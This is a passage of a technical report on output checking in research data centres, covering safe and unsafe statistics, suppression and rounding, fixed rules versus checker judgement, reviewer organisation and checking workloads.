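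Ritchie knows about this case and thinks checkers can ignore it, because a reader would have to know that the judge is in the data and know the value of every other variable for her, which in a real study may mean a dozen or more. He is probably right when the researchers are honest, since an indicator for one person usually comes from a rare "other" category and few readers would notice it.

The argument is much weaker for untrusted code, because the code's author can choose whom to single out. The author can also measure everyone's age as the difference from the judge's age, so that her own value is zero and her pay is a + d. Ritchie rules out deliberate manipulation because researchers in a research data centre can already see the records, and remote job systems keep all the code. But a person who can see records may still want to take them out, as at UK Biobank, and stored code helps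 only if somebody reads it. A data holder could close this gap by applying the ordinary threshold to the number of people with a 1 in each indicator variable, though a determined author could build a revealing model in other ways.

### Safe and unsafe statistics

Despite these exceptions, checkers classify regression coefficients as a safe statistic. A safe statistic has no meaningful disclosure risk in any reasonable use, whatever the data, because of its mathematical form. An unsafe statistic may be harmless, but the checker has to examine each case. According to the Bennett Institute, OpenSAFELY releases safe statistics unless there is a reason to withhold them, and withholds unsafe ones unless the researcher can show that they are not disclosive. Training courses often use the less alarming terms "low review" and "high review".

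Derrick and colleagues describe three questions for classifying a statistic. Is there a risk from small numbers, extreme values or other legitimate data? Could someone learn about a person by comparing the statistic with and without that person's data? Is there any other reasonable risk specific to this statistic? If the answer to all three is no, the statistic is safe.

The word "reasonable" is important because Ritchie does not accept an unlikely combination of variables, chosen to make a safe statistic disclosive, as an argument against the classification. The "safe" label therefore depends on the research project being genuine, and a data holder should not automatically apply it to the output of code from an author it does not trust.

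Statisticians use too many methods for each to have its own rule, so Ritchie and his colleagues group them into "statbarns" (statistical barns), named after the way a farmer houses each kind of animal separately. The statistics in a statbarn share the same risks and remedies. Histograms and pie charts are in the same statbarn. The mean and the median are in different ones, although many guides treat them as a pair. As of July 2025, there were 14 statbarns, 12 of them fully described, according to *Quantitative Data*, a page on an output-checking website.

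| Statbarn | Examples | Class | Main checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequencies | Tables of counts, histograms | Unsafe | Threshold, zeros, full cells, complements |
| Linear aggregations | Totals, means | Unsafe | Threshold, dominance |
| End points | Minimum, maximum | Unsafe | Whether the value is informative, number of people who have it |
| Position | Median, percentiles | Unsafe | Threshold on each side |
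| Calculated ratios | Odds ratio, risk ratio | Unsafe | The underlying table of counts |
| Survival tables | Numbers remaining over time | Unsafe | Numbers at start and end, unusually long stays |
| Coefficients of association | Regression, correlation | Safe | Residual degrees of freedom, saturation |
| Hypothesis tests | t-test, chi-square test | Safe | Residual degrees of freedom |
| Shape | Standard deviation, skewness | Safe | Number of observations, standard deviation above zero |
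| Mode | Most common value | Safe | That not everyone has the same value |
| Non-linear concentration ratios | Herfindahl index of market concentration | Safe | More than two firms, no firm with nearly the whole market |
| Gini coefficient | Income inequality | Safe | More than two observations, coefficient below 100% |
| Linked or multi-level tables | Nested categories | Not settled | Treat as unsafe |
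| Clusters | Cluster analysis | Not settled | Treat as unsafe |

The grouping could save checkers a lot of work. In 2023, Ritchie's list had 110 statistics, and 77 of them were in two safe groups, hypothesis tests and coefficients of association. But the evidence behind the labels is uneven. He considered only three groups very well understood (frequencies, linear aggregations and end points), and all three are unsafe. Of the six safe groups, he rated five as provisional and only coefficients of association as confirmed, which in his scheme means that the conclusion rests on one or two papers.

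### Suppression, rounding and coarser categories

If an output fails, the researcher can often change it and submit it again. Ritchie compares the main remedies on a table of former students, with a threshold of ten:

| Type of education | Men | Women | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| University | 212 | 104 | 316 |
| College | 21 | 8 | 29 |
| Vocational school | 18 | 4 | 22 |
| Total | 251 | 116 | 367 |

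The counts of 8 and 4 are too small, so the researcher can suppress them by replacing each with a blank or "<10". This is simple, and readers can see that something is missing, but if the totals stay in place, anyone can subtract 21 from 29 to recover the 8. The researcher must therefore either remove the affected totals or hide the 21 and the 18 as well, which is called secondary suppression. Statistics agencies often use secondary suppression because they publish the same tables repeatedly and want the totals to agree. Ritchie does not generally recommend it for research, because researchers dislike losing harmless figures and may struggle to do it properly in a large table.

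Rounding keeps every cell but makes each one slightly wrong. If the researcher rounds to the nearest five, a printed 0 could also mean one or two people, so readers can't be certain that everyone in the group shares a trait. The Bennett Institute strongly recommends rounding all counts from OpenSAFELY, where the populations are so large that rounding makes little difference to the conclusions.

In a small table, rounding may protect less than it seems to. Rounded to the nearest five, the vocational row becomes 20 men, 5 women and a total of 20. The true number of men and the true total must both be between 18 and 22, so there can be at most four women. Since the 5 stands for at least three, a reader knows that there are three or four. Controlled rounding avoids this by adjusting the numbers so that they still add up, but it needs specialised software. Random noise has similar strengths and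 weaknesses to rounding, except that readers cannot see it, so the researcher has to tell them about it.

To make the categories coarser, the researcher merges college and vocational school into "other", which then has 39 men and 12 women. Every figure is exact and above the threshold. But nobody can compare the two types of education any more, and in research on small minorities that distinction may be the main subject of the study. Where a merger makes sense, it is usually the best choice, and British training advises researchers to consider it first. A researcher who redefines a category is also likely to use the new version in every table, which reduces the risk of differencing.

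The same remedies apply to the cell of twelve firms, but not equally well. Rounding the total of 1,000 to the nearest ten would barely affect the second firm's estimate. Suppression would work as long as readers could not work out the figure from other totals. The researcher could also merge the industry with a neighbouring one. If the added firms each had less than 60 and together had at least 67, the top two would hold just under 90% of the new total, and the cell would pass both tests.

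## Choosing between fixed rules and judgement

An output either passes or fails a test such as the threshold, and the data holder must decide whether that result is final. Under rules-based checking, it is final. A checker or a program applies fixed yes-or-no rules, releases whatever passes and refuses the rest, and nobody can ask for an exception. If no rule covers a new kind of output, it has to wait until someone writes one. Under principles-based checking, the same tests are rules of thumb. They are usually stricter than fixed rules, but a trained checker may release an output that fails or refuse one that passes.

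The two models lead to the same decision for most outputs, and the choice between them matters for the rest. Alves and Ritchie estimate from experience that a computer could check 80 to 90% of requests without human judgement.

### One table under both models

Alves and Ritchie use an invented table of people with and without diabetes, some of whom carry a genetic marker:

| Group | Carry the marker | Do not carry it |
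|---|---|---|
| Men with diabetes | 18 | 2 |
| Men without diabetes | 72 | 684 |
| Women with diabetes | 21 | 5 |
| Women without diabetes | 64 | 502 |

Under a fixed threshold of three, the table fails because of the two men in the top row. The researcher cannot appeal and has to change the table. Combining men and women gives 39 people with diabetes who carry the marker and 7 who do not, so the table passes. But it no longer compares the sexes. If the paper was about that comparison, the researcher has lost the main result.

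A centre that relies on judgement would probably set its threshold at ten. The original table then fails in two places, and even the combined version fails because of the 7. However, the researcher can make an exception request. Alves and Ritchie give three conditions for granting one:

- The output is non-disclosive.
- The detail is important to the researcher.
- The researcher rarely asks for exceptions.

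Suppose the 1,368 people in the table come from a national sample and the paper says little else about them. The researcher could argue that nobody can see who carries the marker, so readers cannot pick out the two men. A checker might well accept this. If everyone came from one clinic in a small town, the checker would have good reason to refuse. The checker might also notice that a reader who knows a certain man with diabetes took part learns that he very probably carries the marker, since 18 of the 20 do. That risk comes from the large cell, so no threshold would detect it.

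The checker can also ask for more protection than the rule of thumb gives, for instance when the data are especially sensitive and the patients are easy to identify. National Records of Scotland routinely sets a higher threshold for outputs from more sensitive data than for ordinary outputs.

### The case for fixed rules

Under fixed rules, a researcher can work out before submitting a table whether it will pass, and the checker can explain a refusal by pointing to the rule. A professor and a student get the same answer, whichever checker is on duty. *Quantitative Data* notes that fixed rules keep decisions consistent over time and across data sources and teams, which makes them attractive to statistical agencies.

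Fixed rules also require little training. Staff who know little about statistics can apply them, and the centre can tell researchers everything they need to know in a hand-out, as Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, did at its own research centre. Lowthian and Ritchie reported in 2017 that Eurostat's training formally recommended fixed rules. They also described a British network of four research centres where only the Northern Irish centre used fixed rules. Researchers there could not challenge a decision. Staff there still took the same disclosure control course as their colleagues elsewhere, so the network saved little on training.

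Fixed rules can also reassure the organisations that supply the data. These organisations usually know disclosure control from official tables, where strict rules are normal. Alves and Ritchie accept that simple rules are easier to explain to them, although they think the sense of security is unwarranted.

The most complete example of fixed rules is microdata.no, the Norwegian query server. Heldal, Johansen and Risnes, in *Instant Access to Microdata*, describe the system that they helped to build. A program inspects every command before the user sees a result. It applies three main protections:

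- The population under analysis must contain at least 1,000 people.
- The program adds noise to every count, changing it by at most five. The same count for the same population always gets the same noise, so a user cannot repeat the request and average the noise away.
- The program trims extreme values. It replaces the highest 1% of values of a numerical variable with the value at the cut-off, and does the same at the bottom. It repeats this each time the user selects a smaller group.

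The minimum of 1,000 applies to the whole population under analysis, not to each cell. If microdata.no held the diabetes data, it could produce a table of all 1,368 people, in which the 2 might appear as a 7. A user who selected only the 776 men would get nothing, and could not change this by explaining why the research was important. Alves and Ritchie add that the system does not allow any output without a release rule.

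Norwegian researchers were sceptical at first about a service that hid the individual records. Heldal and colleagues report that the researchers had become optimistic by the launch, mainly because they needed no formal application, got access immediately and paid very little. Norway's data protection authority later gave the service its annual award for built-in privacy. Alves and Ritchie, who generally favour judgement, also report very positive reactions, which they attribute partly to instant feedback. An immediate refusal is only a small setback, because the researcher can change the command and try again.

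Microdata.no is good evidence that strict rules can work on a large scale. Its designers decide which commands exist, so unlike most research data centres, they know every kind of output in advance and can write a rule for each. They also rely heavily on noise and trimming, which make a risky figure safer without anyone having to decide whether to release it. A centre that lets researchers write their own code and publish exact results could adopt equally strict rules, but it would not have these advantages.

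A closer comparison is CASD, a French centre that gives researchers secure access to confidential data and sets minimum thresholds for certain data sources. Its *Output Confidentiality Rules* includes a table of research spending by seven very small companies, two small or medium-sized ones and ten large ones. It states that the table "cannot be published", and that merging categories or removing the problem values would make it comply. Refusing the table is clearly right, because each of the two small or medium-sized companies could work out the other's spending. A fixed rule lets the centre refuse it without taking up an expert's time.

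Statistics Iceland takes a less rigid approach, publishing its thresholds as ranges. If necessary, it assigns a project a random or confidential number within the range, depending on what the project needs and what form its results will take. This moves the judgement to the start of the project. But a researcher who does not know the number loses some of the certainty that makes fixed rules attractive.

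### Where fixed rules fall short

The main objection is that one threshold has to both protect people and let useful results out, and raising it to protect more people also blocks more harmless results. In the diabetes example, a threshold of two would release everything, three blocks the original table, and ten blocks even the combined version. Because researchers cannot appeal, the data holder has a reason to keep the threshold low. This may explain why statistical agencies and textbooks often use three, while most British centres that allow exceptions use ten or more.

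A simple rule can also let a disclosive output through. If the researcher submits the diabetes table as percentages and the rule tests only the size of each group, the table passes, although it still reveals the two men who do not carry the marker. The data holder can add a rule about complements, and then another about cells that contain nobody or everybody. Even a ban on 0% and 100% may not work, as Green, Ritchie and Smith (2020) explain in *Understanding output checking*, a report for Eurostat. It would block the statement that 0% of a group went to college, but the researcher could write instead that 37% left school with no qualifications and 63% had school qualifications but nothing higher. This reveals the same fact without a zero, and the checker is less likely to notice it.

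Dominance is difficult for a different reason: the tests for it can give conflicting results. For example, the cell in which two firms have 450 each and ten others have 90 in all fails the NK test but passes the p% test. A checker with discretion can consider which result makes sense in this case. Fixed rules must either specify one test in advance or require tables to pass them all, which would mean refusing many harmless tables.

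Ritchie gives the best-known argument against fixed rules. He starts with a 17-word rule that a table must have "at least five observations underlying any displayed cell", and then tries to make it fit research on companies:

1. A table of productivity per employee may be harmless even if a cell has few companies, because the ratio does not show what each company reported. Ritchie adds an exception for transformed data.
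2. Growth in productivity may still be commercially sensitive. The exception now applies only if the result does not breach confidentiality.
3. Readers may be able to estimate the same growth from published company accounts. Information from public sources therefore does not count as a breach.
4. Some public information is hard to find, so he adds the word "easily".
5. A table about employees may have plenty of people in each cell who all work for one company. The rule must therefore count "the relevant disclosure control unit", which in this case is the company and may not appear in the table at all.

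The rule now has 48 words (Alves and Ritchie count 47). To apply it, a checker must decide what "easily" means. The rule is also circular, because the only way to tell whether the data have been transformed enough is to ask whether the result is disclosive. Ritchie concludes that the rule has become a guideline that someone has to interpret.

The example is less damaging to fixed rules than it looks. Most of the extra words come from the exception for transformed data. A data holder could refuse that exception and keep only the fifth change, which would leave a fairly clear rule of 23 words. It would block some harmless ratios, as microdata.no blocks some harmless tables, but Ritchie has shown that a fixed rule for open-ended research can hardly be both exact and permissive. The percentages and the hidden zero are better evidence that a short rule can be unsafe. An early draft of Ritchie's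 paper also has a note, without examples, that Statistics Canada's guidance is good and has lots of rules, but that it is easy to find flaws in all of them.

### How judgement works

Ritchie suggests wording the threshold differently, so that a cell with at least five units is normally safe. A researcher who wants to release a smaller cell has to show that it is harmless, and a checker who wants a larger minimum has to argue that the data vary too little or that readers could recognise a few of the units.

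The data holder can set a strict rule of thumb, with a threshold high enough to protect people in nearly every case, because researchers can still request an exception for a result that is important and harmless. Alves and Ritchie argue that this makes the model safer and more useful than fixed rules. Their argument depends on few researchers needing small cells. This is probably true of most projects, since people who apply for detailed records mainly want regressions and similar analyses, and use tables to describe large samples.

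The first condition for an exception is that the output is not disclosive, but Lowthian and Ritchie say this is almost impossible to prove, so the checker has to judge what a reader could plausibly know. In their table of 38 men, all five black men are in fair health. Suppose the table includes only men who had recently visited hospital, and a reader knows that a particular black man took part in the survey. To know that he is in the table, the reader would also have to know about his hospital visit. A neighbour might have seen an ambulance at the man's house, but the man might instead have fitted an outpatient appointment around his work without anyone noticing. Lowthian and Ritchie rate this table as "possibly" disclosive, and two sensible checkers could easily disagree about it. The table would also reveal little if the researcher had calculated "fair health" from other survey answers,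 unless the paper explained the calculation.

The second condition lets the researcher decide which results are worth arguing for, so that checkers don't spend time on figures nobody needs. The third discourages routine appeals. "Important" and "rare" have no fixed definitions, so researchers and checkers have to agree on what they mean. If a request does not meet these two conditions, the rules of thumb become hard rules, according to the 2020 report by Green and colleagues.

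A checker may refuse a harmless output because checking it would take too long. Ritchie mentions a researcher who asked staff to release a 300,000-line log file. They considered the request and refused.

For unsafe statistics such as tables, judgement also reverses the burden of proof. Checkers following Ritchie's approach withhold tables by default, instead of releasing every table that meets fixed criteria. Passing the rule of thumb is usually enough for release, but the checker can still ask questions. The two models hardly differ for safe statistics, because simple tests such as the number of residual degrees of freedom decide nearly every case.

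This system would be very slow if researchers argued about every table, so it needs to give them reasons to submit clean work. A researcher with a harmless table that fails the rule of thumb can submit it and hope it passes, leave it out, or talk to the checker first. Submitting it is fine now and then, but if he keeps doing it, the checkers can delay his outputs or stop checking them. Leaving it out is common, since researchers produce many more results than they need. Talking first sometimes leads to a better solution, such as having the checker approve the program code instead of the outputs.

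Staff at ONS's Virtual Microdata Laboratory had an informal policy of clearing the easiest outputs first, and told researchers about it during training. A researcher who sent a few well-labelled tables with the counts attached could therefore expect them back sooner than a colleague who sent a huge log file.

Some centres use prices for a similar purpose. According to the 2020 report, the Dutch centre charges for the volume of output but does not charge for a "light" request that takes less than half an hour to check. The French centre charges for checking time after an allowance of 20 outputs, at an average of 30 minutes each. A price list involves no discretion, so a centre with fixed rules can also use one to reward clean work.

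### The record of the Virtual Microdata Laboratory

ONS developed principles-based checking at the Virtual Microdata Laboratory, and most of the evidence for it comes from there. The specialists who made the case for this approach in 2015 reported that very few of the laboratory's 800 or more trained researchers had needed retraining. They believed that the laboratory refused about 5% of requests, though it kept no figures.

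They also had some evidence that checkers were consistent. About twenty people worked as checkers over seven years, and periodic checks found slight differences between them, but none that affected the outcome in practice. Some researchers thought one checker was more lenient than the others, but even the outputs this person released were well within the safety margin. In one case, five checkers, including this one, independently gave the same opinion on the same researcher's output.

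A strict rule of thumb, such as a high minimum cell count, makes small inconsistencies between checkers less dangerous. If one checker requires ten people in a cell and another accepts eight, researchers may feel the difference is unfair, but neither checker has released a cell as small as two. The threshold gives less protection in exception requests, where the checker has agreed to set it aside.

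Critics of judgement also complain that researchers cannot know in advance whether an exception request will succeed. But the same table would have failed under a fixed rule with the same threshold, so judgement at least gives the researcher a chance of release. The complaint is stronger when a checker refuses a table that passes the rule of thumb, because the researcher had good reason to expect its release.

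Evidence on cost is limited. Training staff and researchers is expensive at first, and when one facility failed to train its new checkers, clearance immediately slowed and its quality fell. Alves and Ritchie report that between 2008 and 2010, ONS released more outputs for more researchers than comparable European centres, with much lower staff costs. Their information came from conversations and presentations among people who ran such centres. They rightly say there is no solid evidence that judgement costs more than fixed rules, but they also have no solid evidence that it costs less.

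All the laboratory's figures come from advocates of the model, and Ritchie worked at ONS while it was in use there. Some are also too rough to compare with another centre's. In the paper with the growing rule, Ritchie puts refusals at about one paper a month, mainly because there was too much output to check. At its peak, the laboratory received 2,500 requests a year, and 5% of that would be about ten a month. These figures need not conflict, since they may describe different years and one paper may involve several requests.

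The case of the five checkers is also weaker evidence than it seems. If each had approved a random 95% of all outputs, there would still have been a 77% chance that all five approved this one. Testing whether they agreed on outputs that ought to fail would be more informative.

The most important gap is that nobody measured how many disclosive outputs the checkers missed. A low refusal rate may mean that researchers had learned to submit safe work, or that checkers let too much through. In the later exam for output checkers, the vast majority of candidates overlooked a saturated regression, so training alone is not much reassurance. The 2015 specialists sensibly proposed testing the system with genuine and fake outputs to see what information someone could obtain, and having another facility audit the releases. A centre could give the same set of planted disclosures to checkers who use fixed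 rules and to checkers who use judgement, and count what each group missed. These counts would be much better evidence than anything in the laboratory's record.

Critics also worry that checkers may favour some researchers over others. The 2024 guide by Green and colleagues finds little evidence of this and recommends better training. This is reasonable, although a centre would find such evidence only if it compared its checkers' decisions.

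Ritchie himself warns that determined researchers could wear down a poorly prepared team until it accepts lower and lower standards, which may be a more serious danger. He wants staff to have the final say and an independent reviewer to examine the rules from time to time. Comparing checkers with one another would not be enough, because they might all have become more lenient.

### Ad hoc checking

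Many centres that claim to have fixed rules do not apply them strictly. Alves and Ritchie say that almost all let researchers argue informally for an output that breaks a rule, and they call this ad hoc checking. It allows a useful result to get out without the expense of training everyone. They still think it has the main weaknesses of both models, because the exceptions usually work in one direction only:

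| Model | Output that fails a rule | Output that passes but looks risky |
|---|---|---|
| Rules-based | Refused | Released |
| Ad hoc | Sometimes released after an informal request | Released |
| Principles-based | Released if the researcher makes the case | The checker may refuse it |

Ad hoc checking also loses much of the certainty and equal treatment that fixed rules provide. A researcher who knows that staff will bend a rule has an advantage over one who believes the official policy. The centre finds it hard to plan its staffing, because its policy says that checkers need no statistical skills, yet any request may turn into a negotiation. In some places, flexibility depends on whether staff trust the researcher. The 2015 specialists advise against lighter checks for senior researchers, because in their experience junior researchers adopt safe practices more readily.

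For a centre with few requests, Alves and Ritchie accept that ad hoc checking may be the cheapest choice. They also put LISSY, the remote job system for income and wealth data, in this group, and consider it very efficient. Its server automatically applies simple, strict rules but can also mark a job as "set for review", which sends it to a person, so the rules can be less strict than those of microdata.no. Users find out immediately whether their code can run, and LISSY encourages them to rewrite it instead of waiting for a review. The system handled 73,000 jobs in 2018 with a small staff.

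LISSY seems to avoid most of the problems that Alves and Ritchie describe. A researcher doesn't need to know a sympathetic member of staff, because human review is an official part of the system. The problems with ad hoc checking seem to arise mainly because the exceptions are unofficial.

### Which model centres use

In 2016, the Australian Department of Social Services published a poll of 12 research data centres in Europe, North America and Oceania. Half used fixed rules and half used judgement. Alves and Ritchie describe the poll as non-systematic. If they are right about informal exceptions, some of the centres counted as using fixed rules were actually making ad hoc decisions.

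The 2020 report for Eurostat found that most European centres by then claimed to use judgement, though France was an exception. The report drew on presentations, web searches and its authors' own knowledge, and used only material in English. It also warns that the label covers different practices. In Hungary's guidance, for example, "rule of thumb" seems to refer to differences between populations and samples, but in Britain it means a crude standard that is good enough for most cases.

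More recent works suggest that judgement is now the usual model, but they did not survey centres about it. *A hierarchical approach for assessing the vulnerability of tree-based classification models* (2025) states that most trusted research environments have long used principles-based checking with human checkers. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (2026) describes established practice as rules of thumb that trained, independent checkers apply with judgement. Yet HDR UK's *SAFE Outputs*, guidance from Britain's national institute for health data research, says there are no established standards for output checking across these environments. A researcher who works in two of them may therefore get different decisions about the same table.

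The published debate is one-sided. Alves and Ritchie found only one earlier peer-reviewed article that directly addressed the choice between fixed rules and judgement, and it came from the same British group and also favoured judgement. Heldal and colleagues defend fixed rules by describing a system that works, but they do not argue that a centre with free-form code should adopt them. CASD is a more direct counterexample because it applies its thresholds to real research outputs, but its rules are instructions to users and include no comparison with judgement.

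Even advocates of judgement recommend fixed rules for official statistics, where staff repeatedly produce similar tables, and for researchers who receive a partly anonymised file and have no further contact with the data holder. The same reasoning applies to a query server with a limited set of commands. In a centre where researchers write their own code, a strict rule of thumb that allows exception requests seems the better choice, provided the checkers can verify what researchers tell them and are willing to refuse requests.

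## Organising the reviewers

Most requests to release an output contain ordinary tables and regressions that a junior checker can clear. A few need a statistician, and identifying those early can save a centre a lot of expensive time.

### Four classes of request

Alves and Ritchie sort requests into runners, repeaters, strangers and aliens. The names come from manufacturing, where planners grouped products by how predictable their orders were.

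| Class | Share of requests | Example | Who handles it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runner | 80–90% | A simple table with every cell above the threshold | A program, or a junior checker who follows the rules |
| Repeater | 10–20% | A table with a small cell and an exception request | A checker who knows the data and has a practical grasp of disclosure |
| Stranger | 1–2% | The centre's first Herfindahl index | A statistician who can work out a new rule |
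| Alien | No estimate | Quotations from interviews, or a file of individual records | Managers, who decide whether the centre should release such things at all |

The shares are estimates from personal experience. The class depends on both the statistic and what the researcher asks for. The diabetes table with two men in one cell is a runner if the researcher submits it without comment, because a checker can refuse it without judgement. If the researcher argues for an exception, the same table becomes a repeater. A runner is therefore a request that is easy to decide, even if the decision is to refuse it.

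Ideally, a type of output is a stranger only once. Suppose a researcher asks to release a Herfindahl index of market concentration, which nobody at the centre has seen before. A statistician works out what the index could reveal, decides on the request, and writes down a test for future ones, such as a minimum number of firms. A junior checker can then apply the test, and Alves and Ritchie now list concentration indexes among the runners. Other strangers become repeaters, because someone has to look at each one. Alves and Ritchie would make a heat map a runner after the first decision, but a box plot a repeater.

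Turning a statistician's decision into a rule for later checkers saves time only if the decision was right. If the statistician overlooked a risk, every later checker will repeat the mistake, probably with more confidence because there is now a rule. The centre should therefore keep the reasons with each new rule, so that someone can reconsider it.

For requests classed as aliens, the centre has to decide what it is for. For example, a researcher may want to take out a dataset she built by linking several others, and the centre may respond by setting up a separate area for linking. It may also refuse a whole category of work. OpenSAFELY excludes some machine learning methods by policy, partly because of the cost of computing and partly because it believes nobody has yet worked out how to check their outputs securely.

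Green and colleagues suggest that researchers could do some of the sorting themselves by putting runners in one request and anything harder in another. In 2024 they knew of no centre that required this. Separate requests would help because one difficult graph can hold up a dozen simple tables submitted with it. The centre would have to check occasionally that researchers were sorting honestly.

### One checker or two

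Green and colleagues recommend two checkers for each output, which practitioners call the "four eyes" model. The two can work in parallel, each seeing every output, or in sequence, with the second seeing only what the first has passed. Green and colleagues prefer checking in sequence because it is more efficient, but warn that it could make the second checker over-confident. A checker who knows that a competent colleague has already approved a table may only glance at it.

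Having a second checker review only the outputs that the first has passed saves little work if most outputs pass. Staff at ONS's Virtual Microdata Laboratory believed they refused about 5% of requests. At that rate, the centre would have needed 195 checks for every 100 requests, instead of the 200 needed if both checkers reviewed everything.

The possible loss is larger. Suppose each checker, working alone, misses 20% of disclosive outputs. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss 4%. But if the second checker accepts the first one's verdict half the time, the pair will miss 12%. These numbers are invented, and nobody seems to have measured how much second checkers rely on the first. Still, unless a centre refuses a large share of its requests, it seems better for each checker to reach a verdict before seeing the other's.

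According to OpenSAFELY's *Review process for release requests*, two checkers each mark every file as approved, approved subject to change, or rejected. OpenSAFELY releases a file only when both have approved it.

Independent verdicts also let a centre estimate how many disclosive outputs both checkers missed. Suppose one checker finds eight disclosive outputs in a batch, the other finds six, and four of these are the same. The second checker found half of the first one's eight. If she also found half of all the disclosive outputs in the batch, her six imply a total of twelve. Together the two found ten, so they missed about two. The true number missed is probably higher, because checkers with the same training are likely to miss the same outputs.

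A second checker doesn't guarantee consistent decisions. Statistics Netherlands (CBS) uses two checkers, yet a member of its user council complained at a June 2026 meeting that it sometimes releases an output and later stops a similar one. The minutes, *Gebruikersraad Microdata Services* (2026), record the reply that staff use newsletters and knowledge-sharing sessions to make decisions more consistent, but that checking remains complex human work, which is why there are two checkers. That is a good reason to have two people check each output, but it doesn't answer the complaint, because a different pair may check the next one.

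Green and colleagues consider one checker enough for code. This is reasonable when the concern is an honest mistake, since a script normally contains no results. But a script is one of the easier places for an untrusted author to hide something, so a data holder may want a second checker for code more than for a simple table.

### What to submit, and how often

A centre can ask researchers to submit only their statistics or the whole paper. Green and colleagues recommend statistics, mainly because there is less to read and because software cannot check a paper. However, researchers who submit only statistics often leave out information the checker needs, and may send one version of a table for a conference and another for the article. A full paper gives more context, but it may still show only weighted figures. The checker also has to read pages of text that carry no risk.

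To get the missing information, CBS (2026) tells researchers to put supporting tables that must not leave the secure environment, such as the figures needed to test for dominance, in a separate file whose name begins with "GEENOUTPUT" (Dutch for "no output"). The checker can read this file, but CBS does not release it. This removes one of the main arguments for reviewing whole papers. The other is that a checker who sees only tables will miss a sentence in the text saying that one firm accounts for nearly all of the variation. A centre that checks only statistics has to rely on training to prevent such remarks.

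The number of requests also depends on how easily colleagues can discuss unfinished results. Green and colleagues encourage members of the same project to share screens, so that they don't have to request a release to show each other a draft. OpenSAFELY forbids researchers to show unreleased figures this way. Green and colleagues consider the risk negligible, because a viewer sees a few figures or records without names and cannot explore the data. Their argument is persuasive for an honest team, but someone who wanted to copy data could record the screen.

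Data centres also have to choose whether to check outputs once or twice before publication. The Virtual Microdata Laboratory first released "intermediate" results for researchers to work on at their own institutions, then checked again when the paper was ready. This made sense when people had to travel to a secure room and could hardly write a whole article there. Staff could also do the first check faster, knowing they would have another chance to catch a mistake. But they still applied the full disclosure tests because they assumed that anything outside the laboratory might become public, and researchers did occasionally present results before the second check.

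Green and colleagues now recommend a single check. They think two are worthwhile only if the first is light, for example if it doesn't look for differencing between outputs. A light first check would be a poor choice for untrusted code, because the data holder loses control of an output at the first release, even if it is labelled provisional. ONS also moved to a single level of clearance as requests became more numerous and complex, ADR UK reported. It had previously used three levels, with stricter requirements for wider use.

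### Escalation and records

In Alves and Ritchie's scheme, a junior checker only needs to recognise each type of output and follow the rules. Green and colleagues would train all checkers to handle repeaters as well, and have them pass strangers and aliens to a senior colleague. The centre should state clearly when a junior may decide alone, perhaps in a checklist. Checkers also need some confidence, because staff who fear blame can protect themselves by refusing anything unusual, which hinders the research.

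If a small centre has no one who can judge a rare type of output, it can pay an outside expert. Green and colleagues point out that the contract needs care, because an expert paid per request could get through more requests by rejecting all but the cleanest.

When researchers keep submitting faulty work, Green and colleagues suggest informal one-to-one help first, then formal retraining or loss of access, with a much shorter process for people who refuse to cooperate. They also advise checkers not to edit researchers' submissions. A checker may approve part of a request but has no duty to pick the safe tables out of a messy file.

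They want the centre to record every decision, in case of a complaint or a later review, but not every conversation. A phone call often settles a question faster than emails, and the checker can write down the result. If the author is untrusted, the record should probably include the explanation that persuaded the checker, since a false explanation is evidence if the output later turns out to contain stolen data.

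In an example from the guide, staff answer 85% of requests in one day and 10% in three, while the last 5% need new thinking and could take any length of time. The centre can promise everyone a reply within three days if it counts "this one will take longer" as a reply. The average wait for a reply is then 0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × 3, or 1.3 days, and two days would be a sensible internal target. Green and colleagues advise against a much longer official deadline, because response times tend to lengthen to match it.

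In May 2023, ONS began asking researchers to allow at least ten working days for a request. By November the average was close to 15, according to ONS's *Service updates*, which attributed the delay to continuing high demand. Green and colleagues treat a growing backlog as a clear sign that a centre has too few staff.

### How long checking takes

At its peak, the Virtual Microdata Laboratory received 2,500 requests a year, or about ten each working day. The one reviewer on duty had a target of half an hour for the whole day's requests and usually met it. That allowed about three minutes per request, which typically contained several regressions and a couple of tables. This speed is plausible when most of the output consists of safe statistics, but it left little time to look for anything unexpected.

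The Bennett Institute's *Running the OpenSAFELY Output Checking Service* reports 447 requests between July 2021 and October 2022. Monthly requests rose from fewer than ten to more than 40 over that period. The median request had five files. Checkers responded to 49% of requests within two days and 91% within seven. Because a response could require changes, some researchers waited longer for their files to be released.

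Checkers also timed 75 reviews in late 2022. About 55% took less than ten minutes and about 95% took less than thirty. Reviews that took 30 to 40 minutes accounted for just over 30% of all reviewing time. That share is hard to reconcile with the 95% figure, unless several reviews lasted almost exactly half an hour and the two calculations counted them differently. In February 2025 the Bennett Institute still reported that most checks took under 30 minutes and most requests under seven days. The current target is to answer within five working days.

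Many refusals have little to do with disclosure. OpenSAFELY attributes about a quarter of its rejections to poor explanations, a tenth to missing underlying data and another tenth to file types it does not accept. A clerk or a simple program could send most of these outputs back before a trained checker opened them.

The most recent workload figures come from CBS in the Netherlands, where nearly 50 checkers handled more than 4,100 outputs in 2025, each spending at most two hours a day on the work. Together they could provide almost 100 hours a day for about 16 outputs. They presumably use much less, since CBS expects an output to take no more than an hour to check and charges more for larger ones. Even so, *Output checking* (Bär, Kuin and Verkooijen, 2026) describes a largely manual process with limited capacity and a rising risk of errors as outputs became more numerous and complex.

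### Ten thousand outputs a day

None of these centres works at the scale that automated analysis could reach. Suppose an organisation has to check 10,000 outputs a day, a thousand times the laboratory's peak. If two people each spend ten minutes on every output, the checking takes about 3,330 hours a day, which requires some 440 full-time staff working 7.5 hours each. If software can decide 90% of the outputs by itself, about 44 people can check the remaining 1,000.

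The figure of 44 is sensitive to several assumptions:

| Assumption | Hours a day | Full-time staff |
|---|---|---|
| People check everything | 3,330 | 444 |
| Software decides 90% | 333 | 44 |
| Software decides 80% | 667 | 89 |
| Software decides 90%, and the rest take 30 minutes each | 1,000 | 133 |
| Software decides 80%, and the rest take 30 minutes each | 2,000 | 267 |
| Software replaces one of the two checkers for 90% | 1,833 | 244 |

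The 90% figure is the top of Alves and Ritchie's range for runners. At the bottom of the range, twice as many staff are needed. Their estimate is also for trained researchers who know the rules and have reasons to send clean work. An author who sends unfamiliar outputs, or asks for an exception every time, would produce far fewer runners.

What counts as one output also matters. If 90% of files are routine and a request has five, the chance that all five are routine is only 59%, assuming the files are independent. Files in the same request usually resemble each other, so the real figure would be higher. But a centre that sends a whole request to a person because of one difficult file would lose much of the saving. To avoid this, it would have to separate the files or get authors to do so.

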